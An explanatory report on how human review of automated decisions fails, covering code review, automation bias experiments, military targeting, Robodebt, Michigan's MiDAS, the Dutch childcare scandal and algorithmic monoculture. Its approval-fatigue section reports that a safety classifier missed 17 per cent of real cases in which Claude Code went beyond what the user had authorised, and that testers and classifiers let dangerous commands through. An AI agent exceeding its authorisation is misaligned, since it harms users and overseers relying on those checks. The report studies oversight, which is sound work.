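The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is close to what Romanchuk and Bondar would predict. However, a reviewer can read carefully, find nothing wrong and approve without comment, so counting comments is an imperfect way to measure attention. A person could also manage far more than three reviews with comments a month. These reviewers had their own code to write, and in an office like this, review capacity may be whatever time people have left after the work their managers measure.

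People reviewed and commented on more changes than before, but the shares fell because the total number of changes grew faster. If the volume grew 3.1 times while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many changes. By the same calculation, they commented on about 1.7 times as many.

The share of the company's pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, when it should have risen if thinner review had let many more bad changes through. In the week or two after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and it would probably have risen if reviewers had begun to approve everything.

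AI-written changes did not get through review more easily than others either. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, they attracted about 9 per cent more human comments after the order to double output, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge.

He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that reverts and quick fixes miss many problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, and that developers may have used AI for the safer changes. The revert rate may also have stayed flat either because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because human review never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. The company's data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

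Software is a favourable case because the company could test a change before using it and undo it afterwards. The findings show that an organisation whose mistakes are easy to reverse can halve the share of work that gets a written human comment without obvious damage over some months. They are much weaker evidence about decisions that are hard to reverse.

Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Among those who could compare, 56 per cent said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began helping to write code, and 22 per cent said it had become easier. Some 47 per cent said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19 per cent said this happened less often. More than half found reviewing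 more mentally draining. One developer said that colleagues in a hurry wanted an approval rather than a review.

Almost everyone in the survey had some experience of AI reviewing tools, and 78 per cent of those asked thought the tools had improved the quality of their reviews. Yet developers who used them reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because people with the most to review are the most likely to seek help. Newman and colleagues also found that authors were more often unable to explain their own changes. A reviewer who could once have asked a colleague why a line was there now has to work it out alone, so *H* can fall even when the reviewer is no less capable.

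The survey relies on developers' own impressions, and only about 9 per cent of those invited took part. Its results also suggest that thin review may be less worrying, because about 71 per cent of respondents said they had shifted towards larger questions, such as whether a change has a sensible design or addresses the right problem. If AI tools reliably catch the small faults, reviewers who ignore them may be using their limited time well.

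### Automation bias

Giving reviewers more time would not solve the whole problem, because automation bias also affects people who have enough time to check the machine's answer. It can cause errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. It can also cause errors of commission, as when an official signs the machine's refusal even though payslips in the file show that the claimant qualifies. An official who signs that refusal after 4.3 seconds may not be biased, because they never got to the payslips.

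In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 online participants to test what makes people accept wrong suggestions. Participants checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers varied whether the first three of ten suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants had to correct the errors they found, and whether they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Participants had earlier answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, in what looked like a separate study.

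People who had to supply corrections made fewer of them and accepted more wrong suggestions. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors, and sceptics found more errors. The bonus had no consistent effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of AI, cites the experiment as an example of the human preference for mental shortcuts.

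The finding about effort applies to many offices. If officials can approve a refusal with one click but must write a justification to overturn it, the form encourages them to agree with the machine. An agency that requires the justification to make its officials more careful might find that they overturn fewer wrong decisions. The finding about attitudes suggests that people who are enthusiastic about a new system may be a poor choice to check it.

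Professionals might do better than online workers checking emissions tables, who have little reason to care about the answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with suggestions from an AI system. They had limited time for half the images on each occasion.

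The AI's suggestions improved the experts' performance overall. But when the AI was wrong, experts who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer at a rate of about 7 per cent. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. Experts who were short of time did not make this mistake more often, but they relied more heavily on the AI, which left their estimates further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on it less.

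If hurried reviewers in a busy office overturn correct judgements no more often than unhurried ones but make larger errors when they do, a count of wrong decisions will miss part of the damage. However, the study is small, and earlier research on time pressure is mixed. Some experiments found that people in a hurry rely on machines less.

Other evidence suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found it tested people on subjects they knew little about, using workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays small amounts for small tasks, so workers earn more by finishing quickly. The Wisconsin judges in the bail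 trial fit this pattern, as they continued to disagree with the tool in about a quarter of cases.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had also attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In some rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer, and in others they received no advice.

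In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at trials with wrong advice and, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

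Cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the system. They changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser was thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Military training may explain these differences, but the study can't establish that. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and cadets are not yet officers making wartime decisions.

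Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials, with no significant difference between cadets and the public. Part of this may be ordinary confidence in one's first answer. Still, efforts to make reviewers more sceptical could do harm if they also led reviewers to overrule the AI when it was right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected the identification.

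### Approval fatigue

Participants in these experiments dealt with at most a few dozen cases. An official working through a long queue may also suffer from approval fatigue, a decline in attention over many requests. The largest recent test of approval fatigue comes from a company with a product to sell.

Anthropic makes Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks for permission before doing anything that might cause damage. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous ones, would replace most of these requests for many customers. The article presents evidence that the classifier is safer than asking people, and the change also makes the product more convenient.

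Users approved 97 per cent of the requests for permission to run commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly every request if the system rarely proposed anything dangerous. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all commands. To find out whether users are reviewing carefully, someone has to insert a request that a careful person would refuse and see whether they approve it.

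A research firm working for Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. In each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier had let through.

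About 17 per cent of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The classifier performed equally well throughout. Each tester met only one such command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. It would be less convincing if those with long sessions were less careful to begin with.

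Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the failure, since about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command before they had much reason to be tired. They may not have understood the command, or may have assumed it could do no harm in a test where none of their own files were at risk. Shorter shifts would probably help a little, but they could not turn a 17 per cent catch rate into a reliable safeguard.

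The result looks far worse than those from the experiments on pathologists and cadets, perhaps because those participants reached their own answer before they saw the machine's. A person who has just estimated that a sample contains 40 per cent tumour cells will notice if the computer gives 70. A programmer asked to approve a command has no earlier answer to compare it with, and neither does an official who opens a file with the refusal already filled in. The low rates of automation bias in those experiments may therefore not apply to approval queues.

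Users of Claude Code do object when a question seems worth their time. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. A plan covers a whole piece of work and arrives less often, and users may reject one only because they prefer a different approach. But the difference suggests that an organisation gets more from its reviewers by asking them fewer, larger questions.

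People who receive too many requests also find ways to stop them. Anthropic reported that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the checks or told the program not to ask again about certain commands. A fair comparison between people and the classifier has to account for this, because a safeguard that most users have disabled at least once protects them less than it was designed to.

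The classifier also makes mistakes: Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that it had missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use. The August results show that the classifier does better than typical people answering a stream of prompts, but not that it does better than one expert with ten minutes and a good reason to be careful, which is the kind of review most people imagine when an agency promises a human in the loop.

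### Review times in war

Some of the most alarming claims about hurried approval concern military targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that the Israeli military used two AI systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. According to early reports, officers had only seconds to decide whether to strike a target Lavender had generated, which would put them in much the same position as the officials with 4.3 seconds a case.

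Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, say these reports were probably incorrect. They write that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If that is right, the most important human decision was how sure the military had to be, and someone made it before any name appeared on a screen. Reviewing each target for longer would do little to correct a standard that was too low, because an officer could examine a case for an hour and correctly conclude that it met the standard.

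The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues describe research which found that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and it helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

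If 20 people do the work of 2,000, the staff time for each target falls by 99 per cent. Much of that saving may come from finding, copying and passing on information, so the time a commander spends considering each target need not fall by as much. A commander who receives the information sooner could even have more time to consider it. The figures measure how fast a target reaches the commander, and can't be used to work out how long the commander spends on it. But the larger staff may have provided some protection by accident, since a clerk who looked up a building by hand had a chance to notice that the map was out of date.

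American policy calls for human oversight of the use of force, and in accounts of Maven a commander still makes the decision. Kahn and colleagues argue that military procedures, as well as an individual officer's bias, can create risk in such a system. If procedures tell officers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, an unbiased officer who follows them may make a fatal mistake. Their experiment tested individuals, so it does not show how common such procedures are.

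### Policies that rely on a human in the loop

Public bodies often name human oversight as a main safeguard when they adopt AI. Relins and Birks (2026), in the preprint *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (not yet peer reviewed), observe that police strategies for AI rely mainly on expert evaluation and a human in the loop. They argue that both suit older, single-purpose tools much better than they suit general-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots.

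When a single-purpose tool gives an officer a risk score, it is fairly clear where the score ends and the officer's judgement begins. A language model can do much of the officer's work by summarising the evidence, weighing it and explaining its conclusion in fluent prose. Its summary may also leave out a relevant fact without containing anything false. The officer has to go back to the original statements to notice the omission, so checking a summary properly can take almost as long as writing one. A force that adopts such a tool to save time will be reluctant to spend that time on checking.

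In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping people in the loop "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He blamed cuts to staff and contractors and did not mention the speed of the software. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, *H* had fallen, and halving a review team creates the same problem as doubling a program's output.

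Rojas wanted AI agents to have as few powers as possible. He said he would let them run without a person in the loop only where an agency had good risk management, had analysed its networks and kept a protected zone around its internal systems. Staff would then be "on the loop", monitoring the networks and tools continuously.

Monitoring may work for IT security, Rojas's own field, where it can reveal that an agent has opened a database it should not have. It would be much less useful when a program has wrongly refused a farmer a payment, because a wrong refusal looks the same on the network as a correct one.

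Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same event, wanted to keep people in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, and said that "you are still responsible for the consequences." Rojas's opposing position is at least candid. An agency that admits nobody will read most decisions has a reason to restrict what the software may decide. Collecting a signature for each decision can easily lead an agency to believe it already has a safeguard.

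## How one fault reaches thousands of people

An official who misunderstands a rule gets her own cases wrong, but her colleagues may still apply it correctly. If a programmer builds the same misunderstanding into the agency's software, the software makes the same mistake in every case where the rule applies. This kind of fault is called a systematic error, and it continues until somebody recognises it and changes the program.

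Scattered mistakes are also easier to notice from outside. Two brothers who have the same income but receive different benefits may compare their letters and ask why. If a program underpays both by the same amount, their letters match, which reassures them that the payments are correct.

People can make systematic errors too, for example when a head office sends a thousand officials a manual with a wrong instruction. But officials who follow the manual still see payslips and talk to claimants, so any of them may realise the instruction makes no sense. An agency loses those chances to catch the error when its software issues decisions and nobody opens the files.

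### Counting the wrong decisions

A simple formula gives the scale of the damage:

wrong decisions before a stop = decisions per day × share affected × (days to detect + days to stop)

The days to detect, or detection delay, run from the fault's first wrong decision until someone recognises the fault. The days to stop run from then until the program no longer makes the mistake. Suppose a program makes 100,000 decisions a day, a fault affects 2 per cent of them, and the agency takes a total of 90 days to find and stop it. The program then makes 100,000 × 0.02 × 90 = 180,000 wrong decisions. An official who decided 36 cases a day and made the same mistake in 2 per cent of them would get about 65 wrong over the same 90 days.

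The formula is a rough guide, since it assumes a steady volume and counts decisions rather than people. But it shows that an agency can reduce the damage without improving the program. Halving the share affected would prevent 90,000 wrong decisions, as would stopping the fault 45 days sooner.

Stopping the program sooner may take less work, because finding a systematic error requires far less review than catching every mistake. If staff properly examine 100 randomly chosen files a day, they have an 87 per cent chance of finding a faulty one on the first day and should find about 14 in a week. If they recognise the pattern after a week and the agency takes three more days to stop the program, it makes 20,000 wrong decisions instead of 180,000. However, the reviewers have to compare each decision with the law and the person's actual circumstances, not just with the program's rule.

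### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover benefits that the government believed it had overpaid. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, the Department of Human Services designed it to look for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains that the system compared the income people on benefits reported every fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

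An annual figure does not show when someone earned the money, so the scheme spread it evenly over the year, a method called income averaging. Suppose a student works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each and claims no benefit. She then studies for the other 13 fortnights, earns nothing and claims one. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income while studying, but averaging makes it look as though she hid A$13,000.

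Anyone with irregular earnings could face the same problem. An expert witness to the later public inquiry wrote in The Conversation that averaging effectively assumed stable earnings all year. That assumption was especially inaccurate for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, an average of about A$4,000 each, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. The government that replaced the one responsible puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

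There were many warnings about the scheme. It drew heavy public criticism at the end of 2016, according to APRA's summary. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected the use of averaging, none of which ended the scheme. The New Daily reported evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. In November 2019, the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year.

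The government kept the scheme going for almost three years after the criticism became intense, about two thirds of the scheme's life. If it raised debts against people at a steady pace, more than 260,000 of the 400,000 people would have received theirs in that time. In the formula, most of the damage would therefore have come from the days to stop rather than the detection delay, at least if recognition by tribunals, lawyers and the public counts as detection.

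The software did its arithmetic correctly, but it made the same bad inference easy to repeat hundreds of thousands of times. Officials and ministers chose to treat an average as proof of a debt, removed the human check and carried on after the warnings. The public inquiry, a Royal Commission, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The commission referred several officials for civil or criminal prosecution. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that she had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became part of a government scheme, but was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

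Once the government conceded, it corrected the debts quickly. In 2020 it settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the government also reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. A single decision could cancel all of these debts because they had the same fault.

### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan gave its unemployment software more authority than Robodebt had. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that the state had accused innocent people and fined them tens of thousands of dollars. Bridge Michigan reported that the state had designed the system to work without human oversight, and that it flagged 40,000 people who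 had made valid claims.

According to the Associated Press (2017), a state review of fraud cases published in December 2016 found an error rate of 93 per cent among those the computer had decided. That figure covers only accusations of fraud, so MiDAS's error rate across all its decisions could have been lower. Suppose a program checks a million claims, wrongly accuses 20,000 people and correctly accuses 1,500. It has wrongly accused only 2 per cent of claimants, but 93 per cent of its accusations are false. An agency that measured errors across all claims could believe the program was working well.

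The state's later figures were better but still very poor. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a review of about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. The agency confirmed about 52.5 per cent of those it had examined so far that year and reversed about 47.5 per cent. The December figure came from an earlier batch, so it does not contradict these results. Human involvement might explain part of the difference if the later batch included more cases that staff had handled.

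Financial pressure probably influenced how the state used the system. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), unemployment peaked at 15.3 per cent after the 2008 crisis, the state cut US$3 billion in spending, and by 2010 the unemployment agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion. A state in that position has strong reasons to look for overpayments and little reason to hire people to check them. The software produced the false accusations, but managers had decided that accusations could take effect without a human check.

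The agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the computer's findings. When a state audit came out in April 2016, FOX 17 reported that the agency still needed to explain more clearly to people why it was accusing them. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, told Michigan Public (2016) that the state should check every automated fraud finding from the period on its own initiative.

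Bridge Michigan reports that the state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017 and settled a class action for US$20 million in autumn 2022. Divided equally among the 40,000 people, that would be US$500 each, though actual payments need not be equal. The wait for the settlement lasted nearly nine years, according to the Ford School.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a childcare benefit from Toeslagen, a department of the tax administration, which used a risk classification model on claims. An official letter reproduced on berthub.eu confirms that applicants' nationality was an indicator in the model until July 2018. Such a model can treat two families with identical childcare bills differently, and it applies the same indicator to every claim it assesses.

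The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reported that parents sometimes had to repay thousands of euros. According to Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, the regulator found the department's practices between January 2014 and May 2018 partly discriminatory and unlawful. Computable adds that the authorities wrongly labelled thousands of people as fraudsters, and that the affair was an important factor in the government's fall.

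The model was only partly to blame for the scandal. A risk score can determine whom an official looks at, but officials and the rules they apply determine how much a parent must repay. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the department had been disproportionately harsh. An advisory committee later found that the department had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and exceeded them. If the department had removed nationality from the model but kept the harsh treatment, it would have changed which parents were harmed but done less to reduce the harm to each of them.

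The department should also have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationality in January 2014, Computable reported, because they had no bearing on a claim. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), a decision to fine the finance minister €2.75 million, found that the department was still keeping them without a lawful basis in 2020. A letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, explains that the regulator increased two of the three fines because the processing was discriminatory. The fines did not compensate any parents.

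The tax administration also ran a wider register of suspected and proven fraud, called FSV. Between November 2013 and February 2020, it used the register to process data about at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Staff consulted the register when building risk models and deciding whether to fine someone over a tax or benefit debt. A single recorded suspicion could therefore affect several later decisions about the same person, even if nobody had confirmed it.

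A parliamentary inquiry, reporting to the Tweede Kamer on the childcare benefits model and other Dutch government systems, found that structural shortcomings in risk-based supervision had led to unequal treatment and breaches of privacy. This suggests that the childcare model was one example of a common way of working, and that repairing it alone would have left similar faults elsewhere.

The dates in all three cases show how long people waited:

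| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong or unlawful decisions | July 2015 | 2013 | January 2014 |
| Prominent warning | Heavy criticism by end of 2016 | State audit, April 2016 | Ombudsman, 2017 |
| Change in practice | November 2019 | Staff checks promised, autumn 2015 | Nationality removed from model, July 2018 |
| Settlement or penalty | 2020 | 2022 | Fine in November 2021 |
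| Time from start to settlement or penalty | About 5 years | About 9 years | Almost 8 years |

In Michigan, the agency promised a change before the audit and the worst figures came out, but people waited longest for a settlement. Stopping a program prevents new mistakes, but it doesn't refund people who have already paid a false debt.

### How the burden of proof moved

Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it. Robodebt reversed this in practice. An average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, but the debt stood unless the person could disprove it. To do that, the student in the earlier example would need payslips for every fortnight she worked. If the notice arrived in 2016 and concerned the 2010–11 year, she would have to find payslips that were five or six years old, perhaps from a café that had since closed.

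Community Legal Centres Australia describes recipients who could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The department was supposed to exclude or help certain vulnerable people, but it inconsistently applied the markers that identified them, and the markers often lapsed. A program that treats silence as acceptance can't distinguish a person in hospital from a person with no defence. The scheme also passed some debts to private collectors, who had an incentive to mention the government's powers against people who did not repay.

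Michigan also failed to tell people properly why it suspected them. A claimant who knows the computer misread the date she left her job can send a letter from her employer, but if she knows only that the state accuses her of fraud, she has to guess which facts to disprove.

When an agency makes people disprove its accusations, they also take on the work of checking them. Suppose each of 400,000 people spends five hours finding documents and making calls. Together they spend two million hours, more than a thousand full-time employees work in a year. None of this time appears in the agency's budget, so the agency will find the scheme cheap.

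### Why few appeals can hide a high error rate

Agencies often point to a low number of successful appeals as evidence that their decisions are sound. This works only if most people with a wrong decision appeal. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 debt notices, of which 6,000 are wrong. Only 5 per cent of the people with a wrong notice appeal, along with 1 per cent of those with a correct one, and the tribunal decides every appeal correctly:

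| | Notices | Appeals | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 6,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Correct | 4,000 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 340 | 300 |

The agency can truthfully say that tribunals have overturned only 3 per cent of its notices, although 60 per cent were wrong. The 88 per cent success rate among appeals does not measure the error rate either, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Someone needs to examine a random sample of all the notices, including those nobody contested. In a sample of 100, a reviewer would find about 60 wrong notices, give or take ten, which is a better estimate of the error rate than the agency could get from all 340 appeals.

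A high success rate on appeal is still a good reason to take that sample. The Australian tribunals rejected averaging, a method the department used across the scheme, so the reasoning in one decision applied to thousands of other debts. If an appeals system corrects only the debts that are appealed, it can get every one of them right while the program keeps sending other people false debts calculated the same way.

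### When several organisations make the same mistake

One government applied the same rule to all of Robodebt's victims. A rejected job or loan applicant, by contrast, can usually try elsewhere, but this helps less if different organisations' systems make mistakes in the same cases. These correlated errors often occur because the systems share a model or data.

Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.03 per cent. If all five use the same program and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20 per cent:

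| Wrongful rejections per person | People, independent errors | People, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,768 | 80,000 |
| One | 40,960 | 0 |
| Two | 20,480 | 0 |
| Three | 5,120 | 0 |
| Four | 640 | 0 |
| All five | 32 | 20,000 |

The employers make 100,000 wrongful rejections in both columns. If their errors are independent, about two thirds of applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but almost all of them can still turn to another employer. Identical errors leave 20,000 people with nowhere left to apply, while most applicants are never wrongly rejected. An audit of any single employer could not reveal the difference, because it would find a 20 per cent error rate in both cases.

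In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that this concentration matters morally even when a single arbitrary rejection does not. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but in their view she does not wrong the others merely by being arbitrary. If every employer adopts her rule, it shuts some people out of an important part of life. That exclusion needs a justification, and the rule has none because it doesn't even help the employers. The argument also covers programs that pass the usual tests of fairness between groups, because a program can treat men and women equally well on average and still misjudge the same individuals wherever it is used.

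Buying from different suppliers may not prevent this, because machine learning models trained on the same data can learn the same accidental patterns. Creel and Hellman describe a system that appeared to detect pneumonia in lung scans but had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which the ambulance scanner stamped on its images. People who arrived by ambulance were more likely to have pneumonia, so this worked until someone tried the system at another hospital. If several companies had trained on those scans, they could all have sold systems with the same fault.

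### A better program that makes everyone worse off

The usual argument against relying on one algorithm is that an unexpected shock could make it fail everywhere, as a single disease can destroy a country's crop if all its farmers grow one variety. Researchers therefore call such reliance algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that monoculture can make decisions worse even without a shock, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

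Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm can use its own recruiters, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or a shared program that ranks more accurately but gives both firms the same list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which both firms rationally choose the program even though they would hire better people if both used recruiters.

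The effect appears with only three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to any employer. Suppose each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely when recruiters produce it, and 0.46 times as likely when the program does. (This is the Mallows model, one of those Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss.) Recruiters then put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the program does so 60 per cent of the time. The average value of each firm's hire is:

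| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 2.241 | 2.241 |
| A uses the program, B uses recruiters | 2.277 | 2.229 |
| Both use the program | 2.236 | 2.236 |

Firm A does better by adopting the program, and Firm B then does better by following. But both are then slightly worse off than when they started, because the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same faulty list. Its own recruiters would reassess the remaining candidates and might notice a good one whom the program had ranked last.

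The loss in this example is only about a quarter of one per cent, and it disappears if the program improves slightly. If the program put the best candidate first 61 per cent of the time, both firms would be better off using it. The theorem shows that accuracy for one firm does not guarantee better decisions overall, but not that the loss is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

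### Do different models make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether organisations could avoid shared errors by choosing different language models. They compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the match rate was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

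Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, competition between suppliers will provide less protection against shared errors as their products improve.

The models may agree partly because of the questions, just as students who have never met tend to choose the same wrong answer if it looks plausible. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that a claim that models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects, and that hard questions alone can make independent models fail together. The cause of the agreement matters when explaining it or blaming a supplier for it, but much less to an applicant whom five models reject for the same bad reason.

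Kim and colleagues also used 20 models to score CVs and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the simulation does not show that every exclusion was a mistake.

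In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) traced part of this agreement to how companies train their models. A developer first trains a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then trains it further (post-training) to make it a useful assistant. Bone and colleagues tested both versions of ten openly available models from ten companies. They gave each model a job advertisement and two invented candidates and asked it which one to interview, then repeated the test with a different name or graduation date to suggest another race, sex or age.

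Post-training made the models better at matching people's skills to the job, but it also raised the share of applicants whom all ten models rejected from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Across demographic groups, that share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent, mainly because post-training made the models less likely to choose older applicants. An employer who tested one model for skill would see only the better matching. The models had at most 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the figures may not apply to the larger commercial models that many employers use.

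Evidence from real job applications is rarer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that assesses people through online games. Applicants played the games once, and pymetrics reused their results for up to 330 days. Each employer generally had its own model, trained on the results of its current staff, but many of the games were the same. Of people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten. Overall, they recommended rejecting 41.8 per cent of applications. If the recommendations had been independent at that rate, only about one person in 6,000 would have been recommended for rejection from all ten.

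When Bommasani and colleagues accounted for the positions' different rejection rates, they still found significantly more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. They then looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected by every company was close to what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be particular to having one supplier assess everyone.

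The comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier researchers designed their applications to be about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ in ability. If some people are poorly suited to most of the jobs they apply for, even independent employers will reject them repeatedly. The pymetrics data don't include how well the rejected people would have done the work, so they can't be used to distinguish these correct rejections from shared mistakes.

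In a simulation, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 recommended each applicant. That is somewhat reassuring, but people do not apply for every job. When Bommasani and colleagues limited applicants to jobs connected with those they had actually tried, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

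### The case for a shared system

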